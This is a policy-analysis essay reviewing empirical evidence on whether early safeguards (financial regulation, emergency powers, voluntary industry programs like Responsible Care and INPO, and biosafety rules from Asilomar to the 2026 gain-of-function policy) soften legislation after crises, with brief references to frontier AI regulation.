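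The growth of regulation after each law is closer to what firms experience, but Romano could include only six crisis-driven laws in the one-year comparison and five in the two-year one, because many laws came too close together to separate their effects. The result also depends on how one measures growth. When Romano compared the two groups by the number of words added instead of the percentage increase, the difference was no longer significant. A regression using every year from 1927 to 2012 found the reverse, an effect on the number of words added but not on the percentage increase. Romano has no explanation for this and relies on the other tests to support the conclusion.

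One of those other tests is weaker than it looks. Romano fitted a straight line to the number of restrictive words in banking regulations since 1927 and found that the count was well above the line during and after each crisis. But the count grew closer to exponentially than linearly. The fitted line implies about minus 4,900 restrictive words in 1933, when there were actually hundreds, so the Depression years would lie far above it whatever Congress had done. When Romano allowed the line to curve, the effects of the two later crises remained significant, but the effect of the Depression did not.

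### How much the response varied

The number of restrictive words in banking regulations grew by 12.0% a year from 1929 to 1937 and by 10.8% a year from 2007 to 2012. But it grew by only 2.4% a year from 1984 to 1995, during the savings-and-loan crisis and its aftermath. That was slower than the 3.4% a year in the calm period from 1977 to 1983.

The size of the savings-and-loan crisis makes the weak response to it hard to explain. More than 2,000 institutions failed, compared with fewer than 500 in the global financial crisis. Dealing with the failures also cost the government more, $87.9 billion compared with $72.5 billion, even before adjusting for inflation. Congress passed six important laws in response, more than for the other two crises combined. Romano notes that the damage was more regional, the stock market did not crash and the recession lasted only eight months, but does not consider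 these differences enough to explain the weak response.

Party control may matter more. Five of the six savings-and-loan laws passed under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, while Democrats controlled both branches when Roosevelt's banking laws and Dodd-Frank passed. This explanation is also weak, because regulation often shrank in calm periods when Democrats controlled both branches. Romano suggests that unified Democratic control may matter mainly in a crisis. If so, how harsh a law passed after a disaster is depends partly on who is in office, which safeguards can do little about.

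Regulation can also grow quickly without a crisis. From 1961 to 1976, a period that included President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programs, the number of restrictive words in banking regulations grew by 10.3% a year. Congress passed only one important banking law in that time, so agencies must have added most of those words under powers they already had. This supports the worry that a small early rule may expand.

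### Objections to the iron law

The economist Francesco Trebbi discussed Romano's paper at a Hoover Institution conference and thought the evidence favored its thesis but was not conclusive. Trebbi (2024), in *Discussion of “Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?”*, objected first that three crises are very few for an iron law. A broader definition that includes currency and inflation crises gives twelve episodes between 1915 and 2016, covering 32 of the 102 years. With some kind of crisis under way in almost a third of those years, it is hard to tell which laws respond to which crisis, especially as agencies can take years to write the regulations a law requires.

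Trebbi also objected to counting words because a law that abolishes a rule may need many words to do it. In the oil and gas industry, Congress loosened regulation in 2005 and President Obama tightened it after the 2010 BP oil spill. Compared with a measure that Trebbi and two colleagues had based on companies' compliance spending, the word count did not distinguish deregulation from regulation. Trebbi found similar problems for credit card issuers and colleges, though the word count did better for hospitals.

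An index of actual banking policies, such as ceilings on interest rates and limits on opening branches, also gives different results from a count of restrictive words in regulations. Congress removed most of those restrictions between 1980 and 1999, yet banking regulations contained more restrictive words in 2006 than in 1984.

Romano anticipated part of this objection and noted that word counts rise and fall with an earlier version of the same compliance-cost measure. That is some reassurance about the general trend, but the two measures could still differ on individual laws, which Romano's test relies on comparing.

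The most important objection to the argument about timing is that people learn from crises. A disaster can show that a danger was larger than anyone thought or that a protection didn't work, and stricter, more complicated rules may then be the right response. To show that the rules were "inapt", as the iron law predicts some will be, a researcher would have to work out what the apt rule was. Trebbi notes that Romano does not attempt this. In the earlier *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano described crisis laws as off-the-rack solutions that often fit the problem badly. The 2024 paper is more careful and says that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy, so it supports the claim that crises lead to more rules without showing that those rules are worse.

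Romano's later study of congressional procedure, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, is more directly relevant to the quality of laws passed after crises. Large, united majorities in the House of Representatives passed important crisis-driven banking laws, often on party-line votes and under rules that let leaders block amendments. Many of the bills never had a legislative hearing. Important laws in calmer times usually reached the floor under open rules or by unanimous agreement. A bill that skips hearings and amendments is more likely to contain mistakes, though this doesn't prove that the crisis laws were faulty.

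The procedural study also found that the Congresses that passed crisis-driven laws tended to have more liberal members. Some of the extra regulation may therefore come from the members' views. A crisis can help elect such members, which makes their views part of the crisis's effect, but a party may also win for unrelated reasons and pass laws it already wanted.

*Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) disputes a different part of the theory. Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge tested whether Congress passes major financial laws only when there is a crisis. To avoid choosing the laws by hand, they ranked them with several citation-based measures, much as a search engine ranks web pages by links. The crisis pattern was strong for securities laws but much weaker for banking laws. They advise reformers not to wait for a crisis before proposing changes to bank regulation. Romano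 replies that their list is unsuitable for testing the iron law, and prefers the FDIC's list because its compilers looked back over banking laws in particular and judged which had mattered.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. On Romano's own list, Congress passed 15 of the 25 important banking laws outside crisis periods. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) likewise argues that many kinds of events besides crises lead to financial laws. This evidence counts against the view that serious rules can pass only after a disaster, although some of the laws passed in calm times removed rules instead of adding them.

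### Whether existing rules softened the response

None of these studies compares crises that struck with good early rules in place to crises that struck without them. Romano's comparison of laws can show that laws passed after crises tend to be heavier, but not that an earlier law would have prevented the crisis or made the response milder.

Romano's figures allow a crude check on the second possibility. Federal banking regulations contained 363 restrictive words when the Depression began and 29,288 at the start of the global financial crisis. The annual growth rates after the two crises began were almost the same, whereas growth should have been much slower the second time if a large body of existing rules made Congress and the agencies calmer. In absolute terms, the response was far larger when the industry already had more rules, with about 21,000 new restrictive words by 2012 compared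 with fewer than 600 by 1937.

The two crises were nearly eighty years apart, and the economy and government changed enormously between them. The number of rules is also a poor measure of whether they addressed the right danger, and an advocate of early safeguards could argue that the rules of 2007 missed it. Still, the banking record offers no sign that having rules in place is enough to prevent a harsh reaction, so any softening would have to come from what the rules require.

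### Emergency powers written in advance

Researchers can make a more direct comparison for emergency powers, because most but not all governments have rules for emergencies. About nine in ten national constitutions specify who may declare a state of emergency and what extra powers the executive then has. Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *State of Emergency* (2024) that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019. At the beginning of May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, 99 countries were under a state of emergency.

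*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018), by the constitutional economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, reports that countries without emergency rules written in advance declare more emergencies than countries with them, as would be expected if such rules restrain governments. However, this is a simple comparison of averages, and the few countries without such rules may be unusual in other ways.

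The study also distinguished the obstacles to declaring an emergency, such as having to win the legislature's consent, from the benefits to the government, such as the power to suspend rights. Governments that could declare an emergency easily did so more often than others after natural disasters, but not in response to political turmoil. Procedural hurdles therefore seem to make less difference when a government feels threatened. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an agreed procedure would restrain officials who see a new AI model as a threat to national security.

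Governments also break the legal rules on emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classified 115 of them, or about 13%, as unlawful. A declaration counted as unlawful if the government did not follow the required procedure, exceeded its powers or kept the emergency going past the legal limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Breaches were also more likely where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because a demanding procedure is easier to violate.

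Bjørnskov and Voigt found in *Covid and the Constitution* (2026) that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more likely in countries whose constitutions gave governments more room to act. This time they were also more common among democracies.

In their book, Bjørnskov and Voigt find that countries take longer to return to their earlier level of rights where the executive can gain substantially more power by declaring an emergency. This finding supports Higgs's ratchet better than the banking studies do, because they measure whether restrictions went away. In Turkey, an extreme case, President Erdogan declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to give the presidency more power.

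There is little sign that generous powers help governments deal with disasters, a benefit that might justify that risk. In data on up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, even after allowing for how many people each disaster affected. The correlation doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths.

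A government that finds one procedure inconvenient may use another. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) report in *This Time is Different?* that many governments used executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency during the first wave of the pandemic. American officials likewise used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. A law that set notice periods and criteria for AI emergencies would restrain officials only if it also limited their use of other powers for the same purpose.

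## Studies of whether voluntary safeguards work and hold off legislation

Companies' own promises are the mildest safeguards, and before a crisis they are often the only ones available. To spare an industry harsh rules later, they have to reduce the harm, the demand for a law, or both. A program that reduces only the demand for a law holds off legislation but leaves the danger in place, and the reaction to an eventual disaster may be no milder.

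Most of the evidence comes from pollution control. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so researchers can compare companies that joined voluntary programs with companies that didn't.

### How firms can forestall a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled voluntary restraint as a way for firms to keep citizens from campaigning for a law. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut on their own. Citizens see the result and decide whether a campaign is worth the effort of organizing it. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard. Firms can prevent the campaign by cutting pollution just enough that citizens no longer find it worthwhile.

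A simplified version shows the logic. Suppose a law would be worth $V$ to citizens, the firms' voluntary measures are already worth $v$, and a campaign costs $K$. Citizens campaign only if

$$V - v > K,$$

so firms can prevent a campaign by setting $v = V - K$. If a law is worth 10 and a campaign costs 4, voluntary measures worth 6 are enough. If a campaign costs 10 or more, firms need do nothing. They restrain themselves only because they fear a law, and they do less when the threat weakens.

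Maxwell and colleagues show that when firms pre-empt a law by acting voluntarily, everyone can be at least as well off as under the law, once lobbying costs are included. In the example, citizens gain 6 from the voluntary action, the same as they would net from a law worth 10 that cost them 4 in lobbying. Firms avoid the stricter standard and their own lobbying costs.

But citizens lose if the program makes a law harder to win. Suppose legislators see the industry acting and lose interest, which raises the cost of a campaign from 4 to 7. Firms then have to provide only 3, and citizens would have been better off with no program. Citizens also lose if firms promise 6 but deliver 2, and nobody can tell. People who suffer the harm but could never have joined the campaign, such as future generations, have no influence on how much firms do.

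The same inequality suggests that voluntary measures that hold off a law in quiet years may fail to do so after a crisis. People would value a law more, which would raise $V$, and legislators would be more willing to listen, which would lower $K$. If $V$ rose to 15 and $K$ fell to 2, firms would need measures worth 13 to prevent a campaign, so a program worth 6 would no longer be enough. If voluntary measures did fail in this way, they would benefit firms mainly by making a crisis less likely.

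Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this theory on toxic emissions in different states. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation and found that firms cut emissions more where membership was higher. That fits the model, but firms may have had other reasons to cut. Innes and Sam (2008) list several, including fewer inspections, less liability for future damage and protection from boycotts, and some of these would also be stronger in states with many environmentalists. The study also did not test whether the cuts stopped any state from passing a law.

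In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) used survey experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. People may respond differently after a disaster, but the experiments suggest that companies can weaken demand for legislation without reducing harm very much.

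When no law follows a voluntary program, the reason may be political opposition rather than the program itself. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may resort to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already ruled out environmental taxes. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described a similar case in 2011. Political opposition blocked federal and state regulation of coal ash, a toxic residue of power generation, the utilities relied on a voluntary action plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stepped back. The plan may have made it easier for the EPA to do nothing, but the opposition came first. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Even then, the EPA took more than six years to issue national rules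 on coal ash disposal.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Members had to adopt the program's six codes, which contained more than a hundred management practices. Each company set its own targets for reducing pollution and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no one for falling short in the program's first decade.

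King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies with high emissions for their branch were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

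King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects analysis, which removes lasting differences between companies by comparing each company before and after it joined or left. It showed no significant effect of membership. But most members had joined at the start, so the result depended on the few companies that joined or left later. Neither analysis produced evidence that membership helped.

The program may still have done some good outside its membership. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outside attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the program's benefits.

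Companies also choose whether to join, which can bias the comparison either way. In an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that if companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help, members will look bad even if the program helps them, but if they join because they were going to clean up anyway, members will look good even if the program does nothing.

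To get around this, they looked for influences on membership that had no direct effect on a given plant's pollution. For example, pressure from local regulators on a company's New Jersey plant might make the whole company more likely to join, but it should not by itself change emissions at its Louisiana plant. They also used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. The final version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of decline.

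The finding of no benefit is more reliable than the exact figure. The early draft, which used a somewhat different sample and measured pollution relative to employment, found no reduction on average. It found a 7–9% increase in air pollution only in some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that companies don't apply what they learn at one plant to another, which is a strong assumption because spreading good practice was one of the program's aims.

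In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation improved safety. One possible reason for the better result on accidents is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions do neither. If so, voluntary programs may work better against dangers that would visibly hurt the companies themselves than against harms that fall mostly on other people.

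Results for voluntary pollution programs more broadly are also mixed, with some researchers finding them quite effective and others finding them useless or harmful (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013). From 2005, Responsible Care required every participant to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, so the results above for that program apply to its weaker early form.

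Responsible Care also seems unlikely to have held off much legislation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research, based on the association's once-confidential documents, that concluded the program was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. But in 1990, a year after the program began, Congress amended the Clean Air Act and told the EPA to set technology standards for nearly 200 hazardous air pollutants. Congress might have gone further without the program, but the industry's desire to prevent regulation isn't evidence that it would have.

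Congress's first response to Bhopal was fairly light. A 1986 law required factories to disclose their toxic emissions but let them decide what to do about them. In banking, by contrast, laws passed after crises tended to be heavy. The resulting emissions data also made the research on Responsible Care possible. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries for lack of data.

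### When self-policing is real

Since 1995 the EPA has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined whether facilities that reported themselves behaved better afterward. On average they had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. But both effects appeared only among facilities that already had clean records.

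This is some of the clearest evidence that a voluntary safeguard can lead to milder treatment. But the benefit was less scrutiny of individual facilities under an existing law, so the evidence doesn't show that self-policing would persuade a legislature not to regulate a whole industry.

Inspection seems to make promises to self-regulate credible. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through after committing to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor history of compliance. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

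The finding about threats complicates the pre-emption model, in which companies restrain themselves only because they fear a law. Perhaps a company that makes a promise to escape punishment loses interest in keeping it once the danger has passed, whereas routine inspection continues. But regulators do not inspect or threaten facilities at random, and they may threaten the ones they already distrust. Threats would then look counterproductive even if they helped. Short and Toffel could compare facilities' past records, but those records may not include everything an inspector knows.

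### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and also told the industry to police itself. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits INPO with transforming the industry's safety. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at one plant would threaten them all.

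The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil drilling. INPO teams of about twenty people, most of them from other companies' plants, inspected each plant every two years. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. INPO then graded the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the heads of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out the grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot, and a 5 meant the plant had problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown.

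| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 companies | 26 utilities |
| Checks | Companies assessed themselves | Outside teams inspected each site |
| Who saw the results | The trade association | Utility executives, and the regulator if problems were serious |
| Pressure on poor performers | Gentle encouragement | Embarrassment before peers, with a regulator in reserve |

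The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could close a plant, and INPO could tell it about problems. King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its assessments of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the utilities joined at about the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC was also changing its rules after the accident, and operators were gaining experience. Rees's account gives good reasons to think that peer pressure mattered, but it can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

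INPO also did little to replace government regulation. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. The NRC had cut one kind of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work, but it still carried out about 6,000 other inspections a year. The utilities had set up INPO only after an accident frightened them.

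INPO showed plants' grades only to the industry. This secrecy probably made managers more candid, but it left the public unable to check the grades. GAO found about twelve cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. The watchdog group Public Citizen later compared leaked INPO reports with the NRC's public ones. It concluded that INPO had found a range of problems that the NRC apparently neither investigated nor disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

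Other industries may find INPO hard to copy. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, gave a 2015 talk subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" King and Lenox point out that nuclear power had few companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish any that shirked. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete intensely, and a developer that shares its safety methods or reports its own failures may help a rival.

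## Biosafety from 1974 to the present

Molecular biologists began policing themselves before anything had gone wrong, whereas nuclear utilities did so only after a reactor had partly melted down. People who favor early safeguards often cite the biologists for that reason. In the usual account, scientists paused a risky line of research in 1974, agreed on precautions in 1975 and so avoided legislation. American officials later wrote other rules for dangerous microbes after an attack, a series of laboratory accidents and a pandemic, so early and late rules can be compared within the same field.

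### From the moratorium to the NIH guidelines

Researchers make recombinant DNA by splicing together genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumors in animals, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Most researchers used the bacterium *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if a strain carrying tumor-virus genes escaped. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* adds that most people doing such experiments were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in managing biological risks.

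*A Controversy On Tape* recounts how scientists at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids decided to make their worries public. In July 1974, Berg and other leading researchers published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind inserted genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and the other inserted DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses into such DNA. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

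Some scientists had already objected to precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told a meeting in 1973 that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress. Black thought people who believed in controlling cancer should "accept some risk", even if a few people died.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with containment that would be part of every experiment's design and match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Low-risk experiments could be done on an open bench, while riskier ones needed a specially built laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The participants still advised against the most dangerous experiments.

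The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, turned the scale into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and banned a few kinds of experiment outright. They applied only to research at institutions that NIH supported, so a company that took no federal money could ignore them. The penalty for breaking them was the loss of NIH support. The guidelines have remained a condition of funding for half a century, and NIH (2026) describes them as a "term and condition of award".

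### Cambridge and Congress

Two weeks after NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier grades of recombinant-DNA work. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in the city, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opposed it. The universities complied with the moratorium, the council extended it, and a board of local residents spent months questioning scientists. In early 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council made these terms a city ordinance.

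That same year, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research, and Representative Paul Rogers's would have given the job to the federal health department. Both would have covered private companies. Many scientists at first accepted the idea of a federal law because they hoped it would override local rules like those in Cambridge, but they then turned against the stricter bills. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September, and none of the bills became law.

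NIH meanwhile began to loosen its guidelines. A revision at the end of 1978 exempted some experiments and lowered the required containment for many others, and revisions in the early 1980s exempted most of the rest. This is a clear exception to Higgs's ratchet, in which controls adopted in a time of fear mostly stay in place.

### Why the bills failed

The common explanation for why Congress left scientists alone is that they had shown they could regulate themselves. There are at least three rival explanations: scientists and universities lobbied hard against the bills, new data made the danger look smaller, and nobody had fallen ill.

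The pre-emption model of Maxwell and colleagues helps sort these out. The NIH guidelines raised the value of existing precautions. The reassuring data lowered the value of a law, and the absence of an accident kept that value from rising sharply. Lobbying by respected scientists made it harder to campaign for one. Each would have helped defeat a bill, so the bills' failure alone is not enough to establish which factors mattered.

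The guidelines were already in force when Cambridge imposed its moratorium and when Kennedy and Rogers introduced their bills, so self-restraint alone had not kept legislators from stepping in. Both the science and the lobbying changed during 1977. In June, specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of gene splicing, reported experiments suggesting that bacteria could make similar combinations naturally. Kennedy cited Cohen's results when he backed away from his bill.

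The moratorium may even have encouraged legislation at first. Most legislators had no reason to worry about gene splicing until the scientists doing it said it might be dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein's account of how alarm spreads fits the two years after the Berg letter rather well.

Self-restraint could still have mattered indirectly. The guidelines let research continue under controls while scientists gathered evidence, and Congress could leave them in place when it dropped the bills. Without them, a nervous Congress might have passed a law in 1977, before the reassuring evidence arrived. That guess seems plausible to me, but no comparison case exists to test it.

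The guidelines were also, in hindsight, too strict. To test the danger, NIH later exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus, and the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Some researchers had spent years waiting for special laboratories they did not need, and James Watson came to regret signing the Berg letter. The mistake was short-lived because NIH could revise its own guidelines without asking Congress, and it did so within about two and a half years. If Kennedy's commission had existed, it would have had its own staff, powers and statute, and scientists might have found it much harder to persuade.

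### What Asilomar left out

The scientists who organized Asilomar kept biological weapons and the deliberate alteration of human genes off the agenda. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect on March 26, 1975, a month after the meeting. The treaty may have seemed like a reason to leave weapons to diplomats, but it had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, ran a large secret weapons program for years afterward.

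Critics also complained that the public had no say. Journalists attended, but nobody represented laboratory technicians, the neighbors of laboratories or environmental groups. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that Americans were already arguing about "human genetic engineering" in the early 1970s, often in dystopian terms. The organizers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, the part of the subject on which they were the experts. The narrow scope made agreement possible in four days, but it may also help explain why Cambridge's residents wanted their own hearings a year later.

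The precautions agreed at Asilomar therefore dealt with accidents by well-meaning researchers and offered no protection against someone who wanted to cause harm. The harshest biosafety laws in American history followed a deliberate attack.

### The laws after the anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. A 1996 antiterrorism act had already required the health department to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, now called select agents, and to control their transfer between laboratories, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. A laboratory had to register if it shipped or received anthrax, but not if it only stored it.

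Congress closed that gap in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed about three weeks after the first anthrax case became public, made possession of select agents a crime for certain groups, including felons, users of illegal drugs and most citizens of countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 then required every laboratory holding a select agent to register, and everyone with access to pass a federal background check. Violators could go to prison. Federal departments also added their own rules. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* reports that the Defense Department imposed stricter security rules on its own laboratories.

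This is one of the few cases in which a field already had a light binding rule when a crisis occurred. The rule did not prevent the attack, and there is little sign that it softened the response. It made the stricter law easier to write, because Congress already had a list of germs and an agency to administer it. The 1996 rule was only partly an early safeguard, though. *Pathogen Security* traces the tightening of pathogen rules partly to the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway and the Oklahoma City bombing, both in 1995.

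The new laws also only partly addressed the crime. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory with authorized access to anthrax. Neither a ban on foreign nationals nor a register of laboratories would have stopped such a person, although closer screening of staff might have.

The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that the laws could hinder research on vaccines and treatments and so leave the country more vulnerable. Dias and colleagues tested whether the laws had hindered research in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus published before and after the laws, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a control.

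Dias and colleagues found that the field grew after 2002 by most of their measures, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. But they also found that researchers published far fewer papers per million dollars of federal funding, which they describe as a roughly two- to fivefold rise in the cost of research. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

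The laws probably don't account for all of the rise in cost. Congress greatly increased biodefense funding after the attacks, and a field that suddenly receives several times its old budget will spend some of it on buildings and on newcomers who take years to publish. Some of the money also went to developing products rather than writing papers. Given the study's results, it is unlikely that the laws shut research down, but fairly likely that they made it more expensive.

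More than twenty years later, the laws remain in force. The government must review the list regularly and can drop individual germs, but the registration and background checks have no end date. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the system's controls on synthetic viral DNA cover only whole genomes, so they miss shorter dangerous sequences. NIH has addressed part of that problem with a milder measure. From July 2027, its grantees must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes.

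### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how it might evolve. The public argument about it began in 2011, when two teams made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012, much as Berg had in 1974, and kept to it for about a year. The US government also issued a policy in 2012 on research that others could misuse. It covered fifteen agents and a short list of experiments.

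Several accidents followed in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, a CDC laboratory shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. Nobody fell ill. In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS and asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily. None of the accidents had involved that kind of research, but they had shown that good laboratories make mistakes, and officials applied that lesson to the experiments where a mistake could do the most harm.

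NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments case by case. The framework was narrow, and the department reviewed only a handful of projects over the next several years. NIH decided that the bat-coronavirus research it helped fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not meet the framework's definition, so the department never reviewed it.

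After the Covid-19 pandemic, officials spent years on a broader replacement, which the White House published in May 2024 and which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review and would place substantial new burdens on researchers. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order also told officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, but they took more than fourteen months.

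The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection;
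4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a host population more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

A new independent body must review research that might produce one of these outcomes, and is supposed to confirm that it isn't of the banned kind. Purely computational work is mostly exempt. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which exposes institutions to fraud suits.

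These penalties are severe for a policy that leaves so much to judgment. Earlier rules relied on lists of agents, while this policy covers any agent and depends on phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the wording will complicate matters. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, has long advocated stricter oversight. He thinks the policy could turn out either too lenient or too strict, according to Huxiu's *Why the New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026).

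The suspension shows that a broad definition can cover research that few people worry about. Huxiu reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the microbiologists' society ASM objected that the bans would impede the response to future outbreaks. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School still listed the NIH projects as paused until the agency issued its own requirements.

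Weak early oversight may have led to the blunter order. Reviewers had examined very little research under the 2017 framework, so when people began to suspect that the pandemic had started in a laboratory, officials could not show that anyone independent had examined the research in Wuhan. The order described existing oversight as insufficient.

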